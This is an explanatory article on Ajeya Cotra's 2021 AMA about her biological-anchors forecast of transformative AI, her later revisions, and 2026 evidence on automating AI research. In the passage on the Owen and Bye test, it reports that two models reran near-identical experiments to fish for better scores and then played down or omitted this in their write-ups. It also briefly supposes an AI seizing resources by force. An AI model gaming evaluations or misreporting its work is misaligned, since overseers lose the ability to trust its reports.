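# Ajeya Cotra's 2021 EA Forum AMA on AI timelines and Open Philanthropy's research, compared with Cotra's later forecasts

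## The thread and the forecast it was about

On 28 January 2021 Ajeya Cotra opened an "ask me anything" (AMA) thread on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Cotra was then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making foundation. Many of the questions were about her long draft report on when AI will transform the world economy.

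Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, expected to give away billions of dollars. Its main funders, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, wanted to spend most of their fortune within their lifetimes. Cotra had joined in the summer of 2016, after a computer science degree at UC Berkeley, where she co-ran the effective altruist student group. Her job was to help decide how to divide the budget among people alive today, farmed animals and the long-run future. Those choices depend on moral and factual beliefs, and the foundation calls research into them worldview investigation. One such belief is about when powerful AI will arrive, which matters because a later generation of funders can deal with it if it is a century away.

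The week before the thread, 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice to people who want to work on pressing problems, had released a long interview with her, *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. In it, she explained the report's method and gave her own probabilities. The report had been online since 18 September 2020. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) had asked readers of LessWrong, a forum with much the same audience, not to spread it widely by posting isolated graphs on social media, because it might contain errors and did not represent the foundation's view.

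Cotra (2021), posting as Ajeya, set aside most of Monday 1 and Tuesday 2 February to answer questions in *AMA*. Readers asked about AI timelines, how Open Philanthropy chooses causes and grants, and her own mistakes and working habits. They also asked about anthropic reasoning (what people can infer from the fact that they exist at a given place and time), the argument that we live in a computer simulation, and whether humanity has to settle space to be safe. Those exchanges were short and have little bearing on the forecast.

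### What "transformative" means

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI (TAI) as AI with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra's report defines it numerically, as AI that makes the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it was growing in 2020. The economy would then double every two to three years, whereas at the 2020 rate of 2–3% a year it doubles every 25 to 30. Open Philanthropy's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* gives a range of roughly 20–30% a year. In the AMA Cotra used 30% and called the cut-off arbitrary. She put it somewhere around there because once the economy doubles every few years, plans made on a human timescale have much less influence on events.

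The definition covers only effects. Cotra explained why on Daniel Filan's AI research podcast a few months after the AMA. She said the foundation wanted to point to what could go very well or very badly without first settling whether a machine can love, or whether one program or thousands will do the work. But nobody can estimate the cost of a technology described only by its effects. As a stand-in, she imagined a single trained model that would bring about that growth if people ran copies of it everywhere, and she forecast the year in which some project could afford the computation to train it.

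Cotra thought TAI could arrive before or after that year. Many specialised models might together transform the economy before anyone can train one general model. Alternatively, developers might be able to afford the computation but still lack the data or simulated environments needed for training.

### From the size of a brain to a date

Before Cotra, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had also used the brain to forecast AI. In the 1980s and 1990s they estimated how much computing a brain does, then extended the trend in hardware prices to predict when a machine of that power would be cheap. Moravec arrived at roughly 2020. Cotra thinks he was about right on the hardware. He left out the computation needed to find the program to run on it, a search that took evolution a vast number of animal lifetimes.

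Around 2015, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, two AI researchers who advised Open Philanthropy, began to think about how to include the computation that search would require. Cotra recalled in the AMA that when she started to examine the argument in mid-2019, she noticed that the foundation's advisers believed different versions of it. They could agree that a model the size of a brain would be transformative and still disagree enormously about how much computation it would take to train one. Their versions became the "biological anchors" that give the report its usual name, Bio Anchors.

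Cotra first estimates how many FLOP, or single arithmetic operations by a computer, it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. Her estimate is a very wide probability distribution. She then lowers the requirement year by year, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computation. She took the rate of decline from a small literature on past progress and slowed it somewhat.

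Cotra also estimated how much computation the best-funded project could buy. For hardware, she assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, a compromise between Moore's law, under which it halved every one to two years, and a slower recent trend of three to four. She capped the total improvement at six orders of magnitude, or a millionfold. That cap is half of the twelve orders of magnitude gained over the previous 70 years, and she told 80,000 Hours that it was "not very thoroughly done".

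For spending, she started from two of the most expensive training runs whose cost outsiders could estimate, those of OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 and DeepMind's StarCraft-playing AlphaStar. Each used $1 million to $10 million of computation. She assumed spending would rise sharply for a couple more years, into the billions, until investors wanted to see real economic value. It would then double about every two years until it reached 1% of GDP. She based that limit on past megaprojects, which cost a couple of percent of GDP while they lasted, and on her guess that computation would make up a third to a half of the total cost.

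A transformative model is affordable in the first year *t* in which

spending(*t*) × FLOP per dollar(*t*) ≥ 2020 requirement × share of it still needed in year *t*.

The forecast uses a full distribution only for the 2020 requirement. For each of the other three quantities, it uses a single best guess, with an aggressive and a conservative variant. Cotra conceded that a proper forecast would model the uncertainty in all four.

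### The formula and the six anchors

For three of the anchors, the ones that carry most of the weight, Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, built the 2020 requirement from a product:

training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × effective horizon length × number of training examples.

The first factor is the model's size, measured by the computation it uses to do what a person does in one second. Joe Carlsmith, a colleague, had estimated the human brain's computation at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or a few operations each time a synapse fires. Cotra used a figure ten times higher, 10¹⁶, because human designs still tend to perform somewhat worse than natural ones under similar constraints, as cameras do compared with eyes.

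Effective horizon length is the time, in subjective seconds, that a model must work before it gets feedback on whether it did well. This is one word for a language model and a full game for AlphaStar. It is an hour for a student who works on a maths problem for an hour before checking the answer, and months or years for an animal if the feedback is whether it reproduces. Cotra considered everything from one second to several years plausible and called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. People with shorter timelines most often dispute horizon length and model size.

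The number of examples a model needs depends on its number of parameters, the adjustable values that store what it has learned. A larger model needs more examples, but the number of examples grows more slowly than the number of parameters. In the report, the number of examples is K × P^α, where P is the parameter count, with central values of about 1,700 for K and 0.8 for α.

Cotra tried the formula on a smaller task, training a model to pick up an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does. She assumed a horizon of one hour (3,600 seconds), 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second and 3 billion parameters, which puts the model between a bee and a mouse. The product is about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $200 million at 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, and she found it unsurprising that nobody had paid that much for such a thing. (Her written-out sum has 10¹¹ where the parameter count belongs, but the total is the one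 that 3 billion parameters give.)

The same arithmetic shows how much training compute depends on the horizon, the time before the model gets feedback. A transformative model in her central case has 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters and so needs about 6 × 10¹⁴ examples. If only the horizon changes, training takes a little under 10³¹ FLOP at one second and about 2 × 10³⁸ at one year. These figures are very close to the lowest and highest medians in the report.

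The six anchors, with the cheapest first and the most expensive last, are:

- **Lifetime:** training takes about as much computation as a human brain performs while growing up, some 10²⁴ FLOP over 30 years, perhaps with a penalty for less efficient learning.
- **Neural network, short horizon:** a model of roughly brain size learns from feedback that arrives within seconds or minutes, at a median of about 10³¹ FLOP.
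- **Genome:** the model has only about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and works like a compact recipe for a learner.
- **Neural network, medium horizon:** the brain-sized model again, with feedback after hours, days or weeks.
- **Neural network, long horizon:** the same model with feedback after months or years, at a median of about 10³⁸ FLOP.
- **Evolution:** training has to repeat the computation of every nervous system in our ancestry, from the first creatures with neurons onwards.

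Cotra told Filan that weighting the anchors was the most subjective part of the exercise. She first weighted all six equally, which gave nearly the same median as her final weights. She then gave less weight to the lifetime and genome anchors because neither resembles how machine learning works in practice. She also lowered the probability of any outcome in which a transformative model would already have been cheap to build in 2020, because somebody would probably have built it. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, the anchors together receive 90% of the probability, and the other 10% covers the possibility that all of them are far too low.

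The compute requirement spans some twenty orders of magnitude, but it can still help pick a decade because algorithms, hardware prices and spending all improve exponentially and their gains multiply. Ten billion dollars in 2020 would have bought at most 10²⁷ FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the short-horizon anchor's median requirement. In Cotra's projections, the three trends together close gaps like this in decades, while any one alone would take much longer.

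### The forecast as it stood at the AMA

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she saw a 12–15% chance of TAI by 2036 and a 70–80% chance this century, with a median of 2055. The 2036 date comes from a 2016 post in which Karnofsky wrote that TAI was at least 10% likely within 20 years. The foundation relied on that claim when it decided to make AI a priority.

Other figures were also in circulation. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* collects the report's own estimates, in which the best guess for the median is 2050. Karnofsky's summary for lay readers, *Forecasting transformative AI*, published later in 2021, gives 2055. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalled the model's estimate as 2050.

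| | TAI by 2036 | Median year | TAI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report, best guess | 18% | 2050 | 80% |
| Report, conservative | 2% | 2090 | 60% |
| Report, aggressive | 45% | 2040 | 90% |
| Interview with 80,000 Hours | 12–15% | 2055 | 70–80% |
| Summary by Karnofsky | over 10% | about 2055 | about 80% |
| Cotra, looking back in 2022 | about 15% | about 2050 | not given |

The 2050 and 2055 figures differ because Cotra reached them in different ways, not because she changed her mind. The first is the spreadsheet's result when every input is set to its best guess. The second is a personal judgement she gave in an interview, after saying that her median moved between 2050 and 2060 depending on the day and on which parameters were bothering her. Readers used whichever figure they had seen. In the AMA, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose own median was about 2032, treated 2050 as the view he would have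 to argue people out of, while another reader quoted the 2055 from the interview. Cotra answered both without correcting their figures. The 2026 retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives yet another year, 2053. These differences are small compared with the fifty years between the report's aggressive and conservative medians.

Cotra added in the thread that her views implied roughly a 10% chance that the computation for a transformative model would be affordable within ten years. She had told 80,000 Hours that she trusted the method more for the median than for either tail. Before the project her guess for 2036 had been 20% or 25%, so the work had moved her towards a later date. She said it had also left her "a little bit more freaked out", because she now expected a great deal to happen before then.

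## What counts as transformative, and what it would take to train

Cotra's forecast differed from other people's partly because they were forecasting different things. One reader of the AMA noticed that Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, had a median of 2035 for "fully general AI", twenty years earlier than the 2055 median Cotra had given 80,000 Hours. Another reader posted the Metaculus question's criteria, which required a single system that could pass a fairly demanding Turing test, score 90% on a set of language puzzles, reach the 75th percentile on the maths section of the SAT, and explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. Cotra thought 2035 was a reasonable median for such a system and said her own might be even sooner.

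A system could do all four without changing economic growth. Cotra had in mind a more capable system, which she described to Filan as a "virtual human" that could do anything a remote worker does at about the same quality, cost and speed. That would be enough to transform the economy of 2020, though a model with some gaps might also do it if it were superhuman elsewhere. Her figure of 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second already allows for such gaps. She multiplied the brain's computation by 100 because human designs are inefficient, then divided by 10 because the model need not do everything a brain does.

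### The dispute over horizon and size

People with shorter timelines than Cotra's tended to reject her use of effective horizon length, the time a model works before it gets feedback. In the AMA, Cotra listed three objections. Some people thought the concept made no sense. Others thought training costs rise less than proportionally with the horizon. A third group accepted the concept but expected a model trained on very short horizons to be transformative anyway, and generally thought a scaled-up GPT-3 would be enough.

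Cotra expected longer horizons mostly because of one ability, learning new skills quickly. The obvious way to train a model to master an unfamiliar branch of maths in a few hours is to put it through a great many courses in unfamiliar maths and reward it when it learns well, which researchers call meta-learning. Each course is a single training example, so the horizon is about as long as a person would take to learn the skill. She suspected that she and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly over how much weight to give this possibility.

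Cotra had already moved partway towards the critics. She gave short and medium horizons more weight after readers of an early draft, including some with longish timelines, told her she was giving them too little. According to Epoch AI, the published version gives 15% of the weight to horizons of one second to about 17 minutes, 30% to those of about 17 minutes to 12 days, and 20% to those of about 12 days to 32 years.

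The critics also thought a much smaller model would be enough. They plotted benchmark scores, including those on a new test covering many subjects, against model size and concluded that models would match people at 10¹³ or 10¹⁴ FLOP per subjective second. Cotra doubted this because researchers choose benchmarks that are hard but doable for the models of the day. Once models do extremely well on them, researchers write harder tests, and this may happen several times before a model can do what a person does.

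Cotra's formula shows what is at stake. Take her 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second and 22 trillion training examples, the figure that a commenter on her 2022 update gave as the report's median. (The formula's central values give nearly thirty times as many examples, which would raise the FLOP figures below but leave the ratios between them alone.) At a horizon of one second, training takes

10¹⁶ × 1 × 2.2 × 10¹³ ≈ 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

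A model 100 times smaller uses 100 times less computation per subjective second. It also needs about 40 times fewer examples, because the number of examples needed grows as model size to the power 0.8. Training it therefore takes about 4,000 times less computation.

| Horizon | Training at 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second | Training at 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
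| 32 seconds | 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 10,000 seconds (nearly 3 hours) | 2 × 10³³ FLOP | 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

At the 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar that Cotra assumed for 2020, the cheapest entry costs about half a billion dollars and the most expensive about $20 quadrillion. At 10¹³ FLOP per subjective second and a one-second horizon, the cost falls to around $9 million. That is cheap enough that, by Cotra's earlier argument, somebody would probably have built such a model already.

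*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the yearly growth that Cotra expected in effective compute (computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms) at 3.6-fold. At that rate, a 10,000-fold disagreement over the training requirement amounts to about seven years. The retrospective treats the horizon as a minor matter, since keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the forecast. That is true of the average, but a reader who puts all the weight on short horizons gets a noticeably earlier date.

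The retrospective also rules out the short-horizon anchor on the grounds that AI can already do tasks that take people seconds. This confuses the length of task a finished model can manage, which the evaluation group METR measures, with how long feedback took to arrive during training. The two need not match, since a model that learned by predicting the next word may well be able to do an hour's work.

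Guille Costa, an intern at Open Philanthropy, had by then built a version of Cotra's forecast with "scaled-up GPT-3" as a separate hypothesis. Cotra said it gave a median of 2040 with the other assumptions unchanged.

### Supposing it came in 2025

Kokotajlo asked Cotra to imagine that somebody had built TAI in 2025 and explain what had gone wrong with her model. Cotra answered that she would probably have been wrong about both disputed quantities, and that a horizon of about one token (a word or piece of a word) and about 10 trillion parameters would have been enough. Her central case has 300 trillion parameters. By the arithmetic above, a model 30 times smaller needs roughly 450 times less training compute. At a one-second horizon, that is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or $5 billion at her 2020 price.

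Cotra guessed that the system would be a scaled-up predictive model of language or code, perhaps with some simple planning or search. It might be a coding model that rapidly trained more powerful successors. Her doubts about a very sudden takeoff, based partly on AI's low revenue, would also have been wrong. The danger afterwards would be the AI taking control of most of the world's resources by force. If things went well, people would use the AI to prevent other catastrophes, including any caused by rival AI projects.

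TAI did not arrive in 2025, but within eighteen months of this answer, Cotra had made the coding model much more central to her forecast.

### The lower bar of August 2022

Cotra's update gave these probabilities:

| TAI by | Probability | Average added per year since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 15% | |
| 2036 | 35% | 3.3 points |
| 2040 | 50% | 3.8 points |
| 2050 | 60% | 1 point |

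Cotra's median had moved ten years earlier, from 2050 to 2040. Her probability of TAI by 2036 had risen from 15% to 35%, and she calculated how strong the new evidence would have to be to justify that change. The odds rose from 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18, to 0.35/0.65, or about 0.54, a ratio of 3.05. What she had seen and worked out since 2020 therefore had to be about three times as likely in a world that gets TAI by 2036 as in one that does not. The same calculation for 2050 gives a ratio of only 1.5, so most of her change of mind was about the near term.

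Some of the shift came from cheaper hardware and the prospect that AI would draw more investment into research. The largest reason was a less demanding definition of "transformative". Cotra had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. She now thought that automating most machine-learning research and engineering would be enough, because it would speed up AI progress many times over. If people would need ten years to figure out how to build an AI scientist, and automated research made the field ten times faster, the AI scientist would be about a year away. Explosive economic growth would then come nearly as soon as if someone had built the AI scientist directly.

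This lowers the estimate of model size, because automating one field should be easier than automating all of them. It also shortens the horizon, because AI research is unusually well suited to short feedback loops. A program can try many small changes to a model's architecture or training method and see which ones help. Developers also have good training data, including public code, their companies' private code and potentially recordings of engineers' keystrokes. Most of the reasoning behind a piece of code is visible in the code itself, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and failed experiments that went into it.

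The new bar also weakened Cotra's case for meta-learning, because an AI developer that mostly does work resembling its training data has less need to pick up new skills quickly. She expected fast learners to come later, after less efficient coding models had greatly accelerated AI research, but she had not concluded that fast learning was easier than she had thought. Language models could follow a pattern after two or three examples, but a person sees such a pattern at once, so this was no evidence about skills that take people a long time to learn. EfficientZero, a game-playing system that some people cited against her, needed a couple of hours per game to learn facts such as that the paddle moves left and right, which she thought would take a person 15 to 60 seconds.

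She said she would be impressed if a model trained on several video games could play a new one decently after a few hours. Something like this has begun to happen. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game. One game is thin evidence, but it raises the possibility that efficient learning will come before automated AI research, rather than after it as Cotra expected.

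Her last change on this side was to give "GPT-N" its own anchor, as Costa had done. The old short-horizon anchor covered horizons from 1 to 1,000 seconds, with a midpoint of 32 seconds, so it put training at about 32 times the compute needed to simply scale up a language model. The new anchor drops that factor and allows for some reinforcement learning (training by reward) at the end, provided this needs far less data than the main run.

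### Objections to the update

Several commenters doubted that automating AI research would have the effect Cotra described. One argued that computation limits the field at least as much as labour does, and that replacing researchers would not make chips faster. Recent records on two benchmarks that had influenced her, the maths test MATH and the general-knowledge test MMLU, came mostly from simple, familiar methods and huge amounts of computation. The objection is especially strong against her tenfold example, because if more than a tenth of the field's time goes on waiting for experiments that AI cannot shorten or avoid, no amount of extra labour will make progress ten times faster.

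*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that compute is not the bottleneck for the research agents it covers. Compute could still become one once agents are good enough to use every available chip for worthwhile experiments.

Another commenter expected brute-force search to run out of easy improvements well before it found a fundamentally better learning algorithm. A third thought that an AI able to automate AI development would have the kind of "deep core of intelligence" that Cotra had said she did not expect anyone to stumble on. Cotra replied that coding models already automated a little of the work and would take over more complex parts one after another. She expected this to go quickly, without a long quiet period before "something snaps into place".

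Readers also found the shape of the forecast odd. The yearly probability of TAI falls from nearly 4 percentage points before 2040 to 1 point afterward, and if TAI hasn't arrived by 2040, the forecast implies only a 20% chance of it in the next ten years. Cotra defended the general shape, arguing that spending on training was rising fast from a low base and couldn't keep growing at that pace if it reached tens of billions of dollars by the 2040s or 2050s without producing TAI. One commenter agreed that growth would slow, but pointed out that nobody knows when, and that averaging over the possible dates would smooth out the drop. This seems right, and Cotra said her numbers would probably shift if she reflected more. She also conceded that her 10% for 2026 looked a bit high and that she was tempted to move it to 2027 or 2028.

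DeepMind's 2022 work on its Chinchilla model showed that training examples should grow in direct proportion to parameters to get the most from a given amount of computation. Cotra had assumed slower growth. She counted the finding as a reason for slightly longer timelines, because she had set the size of a transformative model by comparison with the brain, and a model of that size would need more data than she had assumed.

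Commenters thought this was backwards. Developers had just learned how to get better results from the same computation, and they could always go back to the old training method, so commenters didn't see how the discovery could delay TAI. One commenter pointed out that the argument assumes the brain is the right size for the amount of data it learns from. On that assumption, a brain-sized model needs more data than Cotra had thought, and TAI arrives later. But if a transformative model only has to reach some fixed level of performance, a way to reach it with less computation brings TAI closer.

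There is good reason to doubt that the brain is the ideal size for its data. An animal can double its experience only by living twice as long or taking in information twice as fast, so evolution may have made brains larger to compensate. A developer with plenty of data could then match a brain with a smaller model. But developers may not have that much data. One commenter cited an estimate of 3.2 trillion tokens of public text, while Cotra's median case uses 22 trillion examples. Chinchilla also makes the earlier dispute over size matter more, because when data grows in proportion to parameters, a model 100 times smaller takes 10,000 times less compute to train, instead of 4,000 times less.

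### How close AI research is to automation

By the middle of 2026, AI was doing much of the work at the leading companies. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes how Sol carried out the later stages of Luna's training from a fairly vague prompt. OpenAI's researchers also used Sol for tasks ranging from debugging training systems to running experiments. Anthropic said that Claude could handle the incremental work between major shifts in method, and that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks.

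These companies are describing their own products, and even they do not say that AI can run the whole process. Anthropic said in June that no AI system could yet design its own successor without human help. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places none of the GPT-5.6 models at the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested something close to what Cotra had in mind. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better method of post-training, the later stage of training that Sol had performed on Luna. Each model had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access. Owen and Bye judged the results against Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method recently invented by humans in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing that method.

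Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Sol's method, which seems to be copied from older techniques, achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but 15% at equal running time because it slowed training. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, while Sol's write-up omitted them. Human researchers had to check everything, which uses up some of the labour that automation is supposed to save.

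Newer models did better without matching the original. GPT-6 Astra, which had probably been trained on the paper, got the highest score by partly rebuilding its method. Fable 5.1 tried to do the same but stopped after several bad results. Fable 5 also fell short when Owen and Bye gave it the paper's text. The models had trouble carrying out an idea already known to work, so a shortage of ideas cannot be the whole problem.

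This counts against the view that AI research was nearly automated in 2026, in an area where Cotra had expected automation to be relatively easy. It does not show that AI fell short of her lower bar, because the test covers one invention and requires complete independence, while her bar requires only that AI do most of the work and greatly accelerate it. Owen and Bye also say that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

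AI models have fallen short in other tests too. In CRUX, a Princeton project covered in MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), agents wrote AI research papers that human graders rejected. In November, according to Radar Digital's *FrontierML*, five models given 12 hours and access to Nvidia H100 processors fell below the target on 25 machine-learning research problems. Some of the shortfall in tests like these may come from the set-up. MINT Research notes that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC, a reasoning benchmark, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the testers let it keep its private reasoning and summarised its earlier actions instead of deleting them.

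No model has reached the older, remote-worker bar either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's overall index of AI capabilities. Cotra had this gap between test scores and useful work in mind in 2021, when she declined to infer from a benchmark how large a model would need to be.

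## How fast AI improves, and what the economy shows

Cotra's date depends on the training requirement in 2020 and on how quickly better algorithms lower it. Algorithmic progress was the part of the model she got most wrong, and she wrote in the report that she had spent the least time on it.

An AMA reader posting as MaxRa expected fast progress because human cognition did not seem all that complicated, perhaps fewer than ten major insights were missing, and earlier insights had often been simple and easy to use. Cotra replied that she extrapolated the past rate of progress from two papers, one by Katja Grace and one by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. She suggested asking whether MaxRa's reasons were already "priced in" to that rate. Simple, easy-to-use ideas also produced the past trend, so they justify a faster forecast only if they start to come more often. MaxRa thought they might, because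 a large new generation of graduates had trained during the AI boom and wanted to build general intelligence.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, quotes the report's reasoning about the two papers. Hernandez and Brown rebuilt six image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the best-known model of 2012. The 2019 model needed 44 times less than AlexNet, so the requirement halved about every 16 months. Cotra did not study Grace's paper closely, because most of it predates deep learning. She relied on Paul Christiano's view that the paper was consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

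Cotra then assumed a slower trend, with the compute needed to train a transformative model halving about every two and a half years. Researchers had worked directly on the narrow benchmarks in these papers, but nobody can work directly on reducing the compute for a transformative model before one exists, so it falls only as a by-product of other work. She also thought that halving it might take separate advances in several areas, such as vision, language and motor control.

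Epoch AI has since estimated a much faster rate, which Raffel's *When will language models be good enough?* gives as a halving roughly every eight months.

| Source of the rate | Halving time | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's report | about 2.5 years | 1.3-fold |
| Hernandez and Brown | 16 months | 1.7-fold |
| Epoch AI | about 8 months | about 3-fold |

Cotra's decision to slow the trend explains less than a third of the error, and most of it was already in the paper she started from. Alexander explains the paper's error by arguing that progress looks slow on an easy task, where researchers have already found most of the efficiency gains, and much faster at the frontier.

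### Crossing twelve orders of magnitude

John Crox compared the growth rates in earlier forecasts with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. In Alexander's account, Cotra had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. Algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the gap, measured in orders of magnitude. The rest came from physical computation, partly because companies ran training for longer, which Cotra had not modelled. Her forecasts for spending and hardware prices were close.

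Alexander puts the distance to be crossed at about twelve orders of magnitude. At a constant growth factor *g*, that takes 12 / log₁₀(*g*) years:

- at 3.6-fold a year, 12 / 0.556 ≈ 22 years
- at 10.7-fold a year, 12 / 1.029 ≈ 12 years

Starting from 2020, effective compute growing at these rates would increase by twelve orders of magnitude by about 2042 and 2032. The first date is earlier than Cotra's median because she did not expect 3.6-fold growth to last. Once spending doubled only every two years, and hardware and algorithmic efficiency each doubled every two and a half, effective compute would grow about 2.5-fold a year and take about 31 years to increase by that much. The 12-year figure may also be too short, because training budgets cannot keep multiplying at their recent pace for long.

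Alexander concludes that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations. He points to Crox, who recalculated a later model by Cotra's colleague Tom Davidson and got 2030. But faster growth moved Davidson's date only from 2040 to late 2034. Crox got the rest of the shift by cutting the training requirement from 10³⁶ to about 2 × 10³² FLOP, based on a guess that the AI of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. The training requirement, which Alexander treats as a side issue, therefore still matters a great deal.

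Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had criticised Cotra's report for entering algorithmic progress as a single number. A range of rates would have led the model to give more weight to early dates. With the single number, the report gave less than a 10% probability to timelines as short as the median that Alexander considers typical in 2026.

### Cheaper hardware and more research

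Cotra corrected two of the other inputs herself in August 2022. Her starting price for computation had been nearly ten times too high (2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5), because a newer chip gave more computation per dollar than the one she had priced, large buyers paid less than the public rental rate, and developers were using more of each chip's capacity.

At one doubling every two and a half years, a tenfold saving equals about eight years of hardware progress. It moves the forecast by much less, because spending is also growing and algorithms are improving. When effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the saving makes a training run affordable a little under two years sooner.

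Cotra kept the same forecast for how fast prices would fall, although others thought it too fast. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* had argued that prices would not keep halving every 2.5 years for 50 years. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, the median forecast from superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) in a 2022 tournament also implied a slower decline, with prices halving every 4.1 years from 2025. Cotra's estimate has held up so far, but the dispute is mainly about the decades ahead.

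Cotra's second correction was to her method, which had extended past trends in hardware and software as if they would continue regardless of what anyone did. She now thought a model should calculate progress from the money and labour that go into research. Profitable AI products would attract more of both, and AI systems that did part of the research would add labour beyond what companies could hire.

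Davidson built such a model for Open Philanthropy. It simulates how investment and automation feed back into further progress, and how long AI takes to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them. His best guess was that going from 20% to all of them requires 10,000 times more effective compute. According to Alexander, adding the feedback moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

### What low revenue meant in 2021

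Cotra also had an economic reason to doubt short timelines. If a transformative model was going to be cheap to train, somewhat smaller models should already have been worth a lot of money, but AI companies earned very little in 2021. She expected a gradual takeoff because most technologies had spread that way and companies were already trying to sell models that were useful but not transformative. She said she would bet that economic growth would reach about 10% a year before it reached 30%. TAI within ten years would leave little time for such a gradual takeoff, which was one reason she gave only about a 10% chance that training a transformative model would be affordable by then.

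Several readers thought low revenue was weak evidence of what AI could do. One, janus, argued that businesses adopt new tools far more slowly than researchers improve them. Janus thought GPT-3 would be everywhere in writing jobs if it had existed for 50 years, but that several more powerful successors would probably appear before anyone had made full use of it. Another, SoerenMind, pointed out that productivity often slows after a major new technology arrives and rises steeply only later.

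MaxRa quoted a remark by the writer Gwern Branwen that people had so far applied machine learning to almost nothing because there were too few programmers. Cotra argued instead that companies would have moved programmers onto those applications if they had been hugely profitable. Gwern answered that automating one task often gains a company little while everything around it is still manual, and that many organisations cannot restructure themselves even when doing so would be profitable. The pandemic had just shown that remote work was possible in many jobs where people had sworn it was not. Cotra agreed that these obstacles explained much of the low revenue from machine learning.

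Kokotajlo accepted that low revenue was some evidence for later dates, but he thought other evidence roughly cancelled it out, including the recent successes of deep learning and the large sums companies were investing.

In August 2022, Cotra was somewhat surprised that language models still had not produced popular assistants for email and simple shopping, or coding tools that people liked more than OpenAI's Codex. She took this as a modest reason for longer timelines. One commenter blamed large companies' fear of a public-relations disaster. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than four months later.

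### Revenue and growth in 2026

In December 2024 Cotra predicted that the leading AI companies' annualised revenue (one month's revenue times twelve) would rise from $4.5 billion to $17 billion in a year. It reached $30.5 billion, according to her later review on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. The starting figure may have been too low, since a friend of hers put it at $6.4 billion, but even from that base revenue grew nearly fivefold. Over the same period she was too optimistic about almost every benchmark.

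Cotra's median forecast for the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2026 was $110 billion, with a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th of $300 billion. She called the median roughly a fivefold rise, but from $30.5 billion it is a 3.6-fold rise. If revenue grew for another year at its 2025 rate, starting from her friend's higher figure, it would reach about $145 billion.

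Revenue of $110 billion is still under 0.4% of the roughly $30 trillion US economy, so AI companies can grow very fast for some time before that growth appears in national statistics.

Cotra based her 2021 argument on the observation that AI earned almost nothing, which is no longer true. Her prediction that economic growth would pass through 10% before reaching 30% is untested, because growth is nowhere near either figure. Anyone who still expects that order of events has a reason to doubt that TAI is a year or two away. But that reason became weaker in 2022, when Cotra lowered her bar for TAI. If AI automates its own development before the rest of the economy, most of the acceleration could happen inside a few companies before it shows up in GDP.

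### The forecasts of 2023 and 2026

In November 2023 Cotra compared timelines on LessWrong with Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI. Their medians for AI able to do 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely were 4 years away for Kokotajlo, 13 for Cotra (about 2036) and 40 for Erdil. The remote worker Cotra had pictured when she wrote her original report was close to that standard, so her median for similar AI was now more than a decade earlier than in the report.

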